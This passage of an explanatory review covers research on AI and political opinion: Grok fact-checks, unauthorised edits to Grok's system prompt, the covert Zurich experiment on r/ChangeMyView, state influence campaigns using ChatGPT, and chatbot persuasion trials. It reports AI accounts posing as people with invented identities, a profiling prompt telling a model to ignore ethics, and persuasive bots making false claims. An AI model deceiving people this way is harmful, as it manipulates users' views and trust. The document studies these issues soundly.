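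Newer models do far better. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Responses split by party when participants knew that an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. X always shows the chatbot's name, so the results from participants who saw the name are the better guide to what happens there.

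*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a fact-checker's politics matter, using two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One was instructed to express left-leaning principles and searched only left-leaning news outlets, and the other did the same for the right. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after questioning a chatbot about it. The 412 people in the first experiment used both bots. The 293 in the second chose one, and 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the bot that shared their politics.

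| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots | Change in trust, chosen bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the bot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. For true headlines, a right verdict raised trust by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96, so the net benefit depends heavily on accuracy. If a bot labels 90% of true headlines correctly and calls the rest false, average trust in them rises by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.74 points. At 60% accuracy, it rises by 0.17 points. The two bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, and the left-leaning one was slightly more accurate.

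The bot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, when a bot confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose somewhat less if it was far from their views and they also saw the bot as politically distant. There was no such effect for false headlines. These results seem to conflict with the partisan split over Grok, possibly because a famous owner matters more than a slant in the answers. He and colleagues used unnamed bots, and participants learned which outlets each one used, while people who see the name Grok may also think of Elon Musk.

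These effects are probably larger than they would be in a real thread. Everyone had to talk to the bot and then immediately rated the same headline again, so some people may have changed their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted (a demand effect). No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a bot. The chats were also private. No participant had already taken a side publicly, as someone arguing on X has, and none read an answer to a stranger's question.

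Wack and Warren show which kinds of correction people might get from Grok, though they did not measure beliefs. They sampled requests from January and February 2026 and looked at Grok's first clear verdict on each of 19,042 posts. Grok called 51.4% of the posts true. When they asked 1,000 American adults to guess how often Grok answers "true", the median guess was between 45% and 54%.

About half of Grok's clear verdicts confirm the post that the user asked about. X displays Community Notes only if they label a post as misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote to confirm posts in the sample. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. In a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations, 8% were "true".

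Wack and Warren argue that correction systems neglect people who wrongly doubt accurate information. Results from He and colleagues support this, since a correct "true" verdict changed trust at least as much as a correct "false" one. But the 51.4% share of posts rated true is based on Grok's verdicts, so it includes Grok's mistakes. A request also doesn't always signal doubt. The model Wack and Warren used to assess sincerity classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Leaving out the insincere requests raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.

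### One edit, thousands of threads

All of Grok's public replies depend on instructions that its maker can change at any time. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI, as the company was then called, said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation and that the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

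In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured later that year, Grok would have posted about 210,000 replies in that time, all under the same instructions, though most were probably unremarkable.

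The May episode is clearer evidence than the July one that an edit can change many conversations at once, because the strange replies started with the new instruction and stopped when xAI removed it. In July, Grok's training and the material it collects may have contributed along with its instructions, according to Poynter, an American journalism institute. In November 2025, Grok's answers again seemed to suit its owner. According to Tech Policy Press, Musk said that users had tricked it with hostile prompts, while many others suspected its training. The November episode therefore provides little evidence about the effect of instructions.

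Grok's public replies can also influence its later answers, because it searches X and may find its own old posts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt with instructions to reject any vulgar or inappropriate earlier Grok posts in its search results, and not to take its identity from what other people write about Grok.

People noticed the changes in May and July because the replies were bizarre. A subtler instruction, such as one to give less weight to health agencies in answers about vaccines, could produce replies that look reasonable individually. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders spot such an edit, but it wouldn't reveal a change in the model's training or in the choice of search results.

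### Is Grok replacing Community Notes?

Activity on Community Notes fell after Grok arrived in X's threads in March 2025. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suggest that Grok may be a substitute for Community Notes, but say their data do not show that it caused the drop.

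Someone who doubts a post on X can request a Community Note and wait, or tag Grok and have an answer in a minute. Once they have that answer, they may have less reason to request a note, let alone write one.

However, the projection depends on three unusual months, which included Donald Trump's return to the presidency and Meta's announcement that it would replace American fact-checkers with a system modelled on Community Notes. Both events may have raised interest in writing notes, so activity might have fallen back anyway. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also links the programme's decline to difficulty in recruiting and keeping note authors.

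Bobek and colleagues tested in more detail whether Grok's answers discourage Community Notes. They took 69,157 posts under which people had tagged Grok and matched them to the public Community Notes records. Only 11.2% of these posts had a note request and 4.9% had a written note, so the two systems mostly deal with different posts. After adjusting for the subject, likes, replies and other features, they found no significant association between the number of Grok prompts under a post and either note requests or helpful notes.

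Grok's answer under a post has a small audience, so few contributors would see it. This counts against the idea that people read the answer and decide that the post needs no note. When people asked Grok to verify a post, rather than to joke about it or explain it, the odds of a helpful note were 3.7 times as high as for otherwise similar posts. Dubious posts evidently attract both requests to Grok and notes.

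Very misleading posts attract both more Grok prompts and more notes, which could hide a modest effect of Grok discouraging people from writing notes. Every post in the analysis had at least one Grok prompt, so the analysis can't compare posts with Grok to posts without it. It would also miss the effect of contributors leaving Community Notes altogether because they felt Grok had made their work pointless. Their absence would reduce notes on all posts, whether or not anyone had tagged Grok.

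Later data show that people still write notes on posts that others ask Grok about. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 15.6% of the posts had at least one note, and on 45.5% of those, the first note came before the first request to Grok. Some of these notes will have come from AI writers, which X did not allow in early 2025, but the R Street figures show that human output was also holding steady by then. Grok may have reduced the number of notes when it arrived, but there is no sign that it is driving people out of the programme.

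Community Notes is rarely a quick alternative to asking Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a visible note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But a visible note is shown to everyone who sees the post, while Grok's answer stays further down the thread.

The tags that Grok fails to answer could provide a better test of whether Grok displaces notes. If it does, and if tags go unanswered largely by chance, posts without an answer should later attract more note requests than posts with one.

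## AI accounts that argue while posing as people

Everybody in a thread can see that Grok's reply comes from a chatbot. But when someone has a model write for an account with an ordinary username, other users will probably assume that its arguments, and any personal experience it describes, come from a real person. In 2025, researchers revealed that they had run such accounts for four months on Reddit, a site of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators.

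### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply convinces the author to reconsider or modify their view, they award the commenter a delta (Δ), a public mark that regular commenters collect.

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used deltas to measure persuasion in an experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025. They describe it in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across the three.

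| Kind of reply | What the model worked from | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, answered by a version of GPT-4o with extra training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
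| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and one of the group's accounts posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After excluding deleted posts, the researchers analysed 478. They concluded that the AI had persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did, "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

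### Was the AI really six times as persuasive?

The experiment randomly assigned which kind of AI reply a post got, but not whether an AI or a person replied. The human baseline includes every direct reply, even hurried ones, while each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts. If half of the human replies were one-line objections that never earned a delta, and the other half earned one 6% of the time, the average would be 3%, but an AI would have to beat 6% to outdo the people who were seriously trying. The 3% figure looks about right, since *ARGUS* (2026) describes a sample of older comments from the forum in which 2.3% had earned a delta.

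The deleted posts are a bigger problem. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, because they were deleted after the AI had replied. People who delete their posts probably award few deltas, so counting only the surviving posts raises the success rate. The researchers don't say whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

If the three groups were equally large, the AI replies earned about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. In the worst case, they earned none on the deleted posts, and the overall rate would be 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which includes comments the analysis left out. Both rates are more than twice the human baseline, but far below six times.

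The researchers also compared the AI with individual commenters, which partly addresses the concern about hurried replies. The personalised replies did better than 99% of people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of the experts among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas. But the community-aligned replies, with their 9% success rate, beat only 75% of the experts. If the true rate for AI replies was closer to the worst case, the AI argued about as well as a good regular on the forum, and many experts did better.

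Two other possible biases look less serious. Early replies may have an advantage, but the results held when the researchers controlled for timing. The AI replies might also have reduced the deltas awarded to human replies on the same post, lowering the human baseline, but the human success rate during the experiment did not differ significantly from the rate in the year before.

A delta is also a weaker sign of persuasion than it sounds. In an example from the abstract, a user who had posted about teachers' pay awarded one with thanks for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored", which falls well short of abandoning the opinion. Users award deltas publicly in a forum meant for changing your mind, and nobody asked them a month later what they thought. They had also invited the arguments, so the experiment offers little guide to how voters would respond to a campaign they hadn't asked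 to hear from. It didn't measure the effect on people who only read the thread, either.

The best-supported result is that AI replies could earn deltas at least as often as the average human reply, from people who presumably thought they were talking to a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later added a comparison that had been missing, with skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers. It found the AI more persuasive, but with recruited participants in set conversations.

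The comparison between personalised and generic replies is randomised, apart from the deleted posts, and it found almost no difference. But with about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 percentage points either way, so a substantial benefit from personalisation could have gone undetected. The evidence that community-aligned replies did worse than generic ones is somewhat stronger, but the gap is only just statistically significant.

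### Invented lives

The AI accounts could also make up whatever personal history suited the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. Some of these claims were as mild as working in tech, but all were false because a model had written them.

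The comments also made other claims to authority. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% drew on supposed personal experience. Earlier studies of human counterarguments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority. Those human comments came from other threads, so the difference may partly reflect the topics.

It is unclear how much the false identities contributed to the AI's success. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the text of the comments but did not test whether those with an invented identity earned more deltas. The archive also does not show which comments were personalised. If the invented stories accounted for much of the AI's success, the experiment partly measured how well lying works, and a human commenter willing to lie might also have done better than 3%.

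### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university for an apology and for the research not to be published.

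The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They also said that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. If every comment was checked, a researcher approved the one in which the AI posed as someone who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15.

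404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instruction given to the model that profiled Reddit users. The instruction falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and it told the model that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The university's role is harder to judge. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university's ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university says the lead researcher started the study only after leaving in September. The moderators say the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" in the original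 plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university at first told the moderators that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. It did give the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish and later apologised.

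Researchers can sometimes justify studying people without their prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the usual conditions. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place inside a community, researchers need permission from whoever is in charge, as they would from the head of a school.

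The researchers have a reasonable case for their method. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, but such a test can't show how people react to replies to their live posts. The researchers' case is much weaker on the other conditions. They didn't have the moderators' permission, and the people who had argued with the accounts learned about the study from someone else. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category. Such false identities also seem unnecessary, because a model can argue about sexual violence without claiming to have suffered it.

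### What later studies can do

The dispute has left the evidence hard to verify. The results exist only as an abstract, and the released comments carry no labels for the three conditions, so outsiders can't redo the main analysis or check what happened on the deleted posts. The decision not to publish may discourage similar experiments, as the moderators intended, but it also makes the "six times" figure harder to correct.

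The Zurich committee has said it will coordinate with online communities before approving experiments on them. That gives moderators nearly a veto, and forums that agree to take part may differ from those that refuse. Even studies that only analyze public posts have drawn objections. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit data whose authors retracted it after extensive complaints.

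Moderators sometimes agree to research on their forums. An r/ChangeMyView moderator told Retraction Watch, for its article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum had taken part in earlier studies and was happy to help researchers who asked first. Researchers could ask members to consent to a study in which some accounts may be run by AI over the coming months, then reveal which ones at the end. Members who had agreed would be more suspicious than usual, so the experiment would probably underestimate the influence of hidden AI accounts. Having models avoid invented identities would lower the risk further, but it would also leave out a tactic that a real campaign would surely use.

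People who run covert campaigns don't face these limits. Much of what the public knows about such campaigns therefore comes from companies that caught them.

### Counting posts that nobody has labelled

No one has a reliable figure for how many social media posts language models write, and some guesses are very high. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article claimed, without evidence, that Reddit was "basically 95% bots".

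A detector can be used to estimate the share of posts that AI wrote, but the estimate depends heavily on how often the detector wrongly flags human posts. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI posts, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 8% of all posts in a forum. If x is the share that AI wrote, then 0.08 = 0.8x + 0.05(1 − x), which makes x equal to 4%. If the detector wrongly flags only 2% of human posts, the same 8% implies that AI wrote 7.7% of all posts. If it wrongly flags 8%, there may be no AI posts in the forum.

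To choose between these answers, researchers need to know how often the detector is wrong on that forum, which has its own slang and mix of writers, and how often it misses text from current models, including text that people have edited. In 2024 an executive at a company that tracks online manipulation said in the Dark Reading article *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that reliable detection did not exist and that false alarms had led to students being punished. His company sells related services, and detectors have changed since then, but the arithmetic applies to any detector whose error rates are uncertain.

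Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many commenters are fake, because real people can use AI and propagandists can write every word by hand. A resident who has ChatGPT tidy up a complaint about the high street, for example, is still a real person with a real complaint.

The Zurich accounts give a rough idea of what users and platforms notice. The researchers report that no user raised the suspicion that AI was writing the comments. But Reddit's own systems or staff noticed enough to remove some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms before the researchers revealed the experiment. Of the 34 accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed count, the moderators listed only 13 as still active, and Reddit had removed the rest. A platform can see how an account behaves as well as what it writes, and the behavior may be a better clue. Lee nevertheless said the company had not known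 about the experiment until it was over.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers what the operators did and how far their material spread.

The Iranian campaign is the closer match to the Zurich experiment, because its operators generated batches of comments on politics in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators did better with seven invented journalists, whose articles they polished with ChatGPT and pitched to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook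 followers, though far fewer people will have read any one article.

The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees produced much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

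The story that spread furthest began with an offline deception. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place. After a Polish report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry for people who profess support for Bandera.

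The operators' accounts of their own success call for some caution, because the operators wrote them for their bosses and took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its product did little harm and that it catches those who misuse it. OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports. Still, the contrast between the comments and the planted stories is believable, since likes and replies are public and the reactions to the forgeries left a record.

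AI seems to have helped the two campaigns in different ways. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians mostly used it as a shortcut, which helped get them caught. He thought it was more valuable to the Iranians, because it gave them English that legitimate outlets would publish. He said an operation like theirs would have struggled much more a few years earlier.

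Other campaigns that OpenAI reported in 2026 also used respectable fronts or joined existing arguments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used OpenAI's models in operations aimed at American arguments about AI. None of these reports measured whether anyone changed their mind.

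### A crowd of invented neighbours

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that AI could remove the limits that had held back earlier campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The accounts adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

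The main danger they describe is a false impression of agreement. For example, a developer who wants the high street closed to cars could use AI to run 20 accounts posing as local residents, including a retired bus driver and a young mother. The accounts post about bin collections and school fairs for months, then begin to support the closure at different times and for different reasons. A reader who would have dismissed a single argument might conclude that most of the town supports the closure, and be less willing to object.

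The Zurich experiment did not test this, because its accounts left 1,532 archived comments on 1,515 threads and so almost never appeared together. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms are conditional and that platform design and growing public scepticism could limit them. They also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians, and to fill the web with text that later language models will learn from.

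Sceptics reply that propagandists have always had enough text but lack an audience. LAist reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made this argument to reporters in May 2024, saying that a campaign will struggle without a credible way to reach people. OpenAI had just published its first report on such campaigns, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which found that the company's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. The ignored Iranian comments of 2026 suggest that campaigns still struggle to find an audience, even with much better models.

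Schroeder and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for this view. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators. They argue that a swarm of AI accounts could build its own audience by joining communities, staying for months and learning which messages work.

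How right the sceptics are probably depends on where the accounts post. On X, a new account has few followers, and the ranking system may show its posts to almost nobody. On r/ChangeMyView, people who start a thread read the replies because they asked for them, so the Zurich accounts didn't need followers. They collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. But they earned 137 deltas in four months, too few to swing a national election, and a campaign a thousand times larger would be much harder to hide. A town forum with 300 active members seems more vulnerable, because 20 invented residents would make up a noticeable share of the conversation.

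Fully automatic swarms may also arrive later than teams that combine AI and people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes such a hybrid as the most plausible near-term threat, with AI supplying volume and people supplying local knowledge and credibility. Models trained on little text in a local language may need human help. The Russian campaign in Latin America, with its unwitting local staff, is already a hybrid of this kind.

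AI accounts can do some harm without persuading anyone. After the Zurich experiment became public, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Schroeder and colleagues note that some campaigns may welcome exposure because it spreads the same doubt. Residents who have read about fake neighbours may start to dismiss real ones, so the shopkeeper who complains about the closure may have to prove she is a real person.

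## Talking politics with an AI, and AI as mediator

Chatbots can change people's minds about politics even when people know they are talking to an AI. In the two largest trials, which *Nature* and *Science* published in December 2025, all participants knew this, and on average they still moved towards the AI's side. Other researchers have used such conversations to reduce hostility between parties, which also works at first, but most of the effect is gone within weeks.

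### Bots that argue for one side

The *Nature* trial, by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, took place during real election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its American part had 2,306 participants, who rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and were randomly assigned a chatbot that promoted one of the two. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, explain that each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual.

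Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts that shift at roughly 10 to 14 points.

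Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, while many Massachusetts voters may have given psychedelics little thought. That would explain the pattern, and it fits another finding, that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade.

About a third of the effect remained a month later. If that share holds for the Trump voters, their 3.9-point shift would have shrunk to a little over one point. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted when asked straight after the chat. This is less likely to explain their answers a month later.

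The *Science* trial was much larger and tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants needed to complete only two turns to be paid, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Across everything the researchers tried, the chats moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

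| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

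For the third row, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade the user most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot without the resources of a large AI company.

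The last row should reassure people who worry about messages tailored to each voter's profile. Personalisation made messages more persuasive, but by less than one point with every method the researchers tried. The hidden accounts on r/ChangeMyView also earned about as many deltas with generic replies as with personalised ones.

### Why persuasive bots make more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (drawing out the voter's own experiences), moved people less than the model told only to be persuasive, although both techniques work for human campaigners.

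Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, and telling a model to use facts may also make it sound more confident. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of facts more directly in the *Nature* trial. When they stopped their chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

Claims become less accurate as the bot makes more of them. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British trial were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed. The bot would then make 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate. That is between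 six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the trial's average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to make the bots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Rand's explanation for the false claims is that a bot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. If so, a bot that made only true claims could still be very persuasive on subjects with plenty of evidence for its side.

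In the *Nature* trial, bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots for left-leaning ones in all three countries, although all were instructed to be factual. A right-leaning campaign that used such a bot would therefore mislead its own audience more often than a left-leaning one would, even without intending to.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real British petitions. The chats had a sizeable effect on signing, but their effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A bot that moves opinion by 10 points may therefore be no better at getting signatures than one that moves it by 5.

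### What people ask when nobody assigns a topic

In these trials, the researchers chose the subject, gave the model a side and paid people to take part. Ordinary use is very different. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, even under a broad definition that includes questions about benefits and official forms. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, about a quarter asked for help with writing or documents, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

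In the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users stated a position in 8.2% of those. So fewer than three conversations in a thousand contained a political position that a chatbot could have disputed. The collections aren't representative of all users, and political content was much more common (18.7%) in chats that people had chosen to share publicly.

Ordinary chats with AI can become more like debates when the stakes rise. After the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Trump, American users' political chats became more opinionated and emotional, while those of users elsewhere did not.

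A general assistant could influence its users' political views in passing, without having to find people willing to talk to it as a campaign bot does. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern University, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot asked about dinner might mention that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Neither of the two trials tested persuasion that indirect.

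### Discussing policy with a model that has no side

A language model can change its users' opinions even when it hasn't been instructed to persuade them, and it is hard to judge whether that influence is good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing it with the effect of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts with competing views. If a chatbot shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, its influence is easier to defend, whichever party benefits.

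The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed a policy topic, such as taxes or voting rules, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers compared the average change in support for 65 proposals with the change in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy chats, but there was no such link in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects.

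This is mildly reassuring, but two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the researchers left out immigration and other subjects where the facts had changed since the polls.

In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chats it was practically unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that only the deliberative polls had people meet members of the other party.

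A small experiment supports the idea that agreeable bots change fewer minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a bot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after a balanced bot and 33% after one that always agreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced bots was statistically significant. The study had 83 participants in three groups, so different answers from a few people would have changed the result.

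### Bots that speak for the other party

Many people would rather not talk politics with the other side. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured this by offering Americans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration and time spent thinking about their own death. The average participant would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid talking with a human from the other party, and 5.06 minutes to avoid talking with a bot that represented that party.

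Talking to the bot also made people like the other party more. Democrats who spent ten minutes asking a bot in the role of a typical Republican about environmental policy rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100 for warmth. The rating was 17.0 among Democrats who debated cats and dogs with a bot and 17.1 among those who played Space Invaders. In a second experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, the difference was 9.75 points immediately after a five-minute chat. A week later it was 1.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pooling both follow-ups leaves a faint effect (d = 0.12).

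The chats probably worked by correcting a mistake. Democrats believed that the typical Republican opposed buying green products, when the average Republican was moderately in favour. The bot also understated Republicans' support, but by less than Democrats did, so talking to it brought Democrats closer to the truth. Republicans were nearly right about Democrats to begin with and learned less.

Some of the immediate warmth may be a demand effect, because people who have just asked a "Republican" polite questions can guess why researchers want them to rate Republicans. A test of behaviour, in which participants had to go through with their choice, is more convincing. After a chat about immigration, 67% chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group.

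In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Americans to each choose an issue, state a view and then talk to a bot. The bot claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them, so the researchers could separate the effect of its party from the effect of its opinion. Before the chat, participants felt an average of 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers compared each of the other groups with people whose bot shared both their party and their view.

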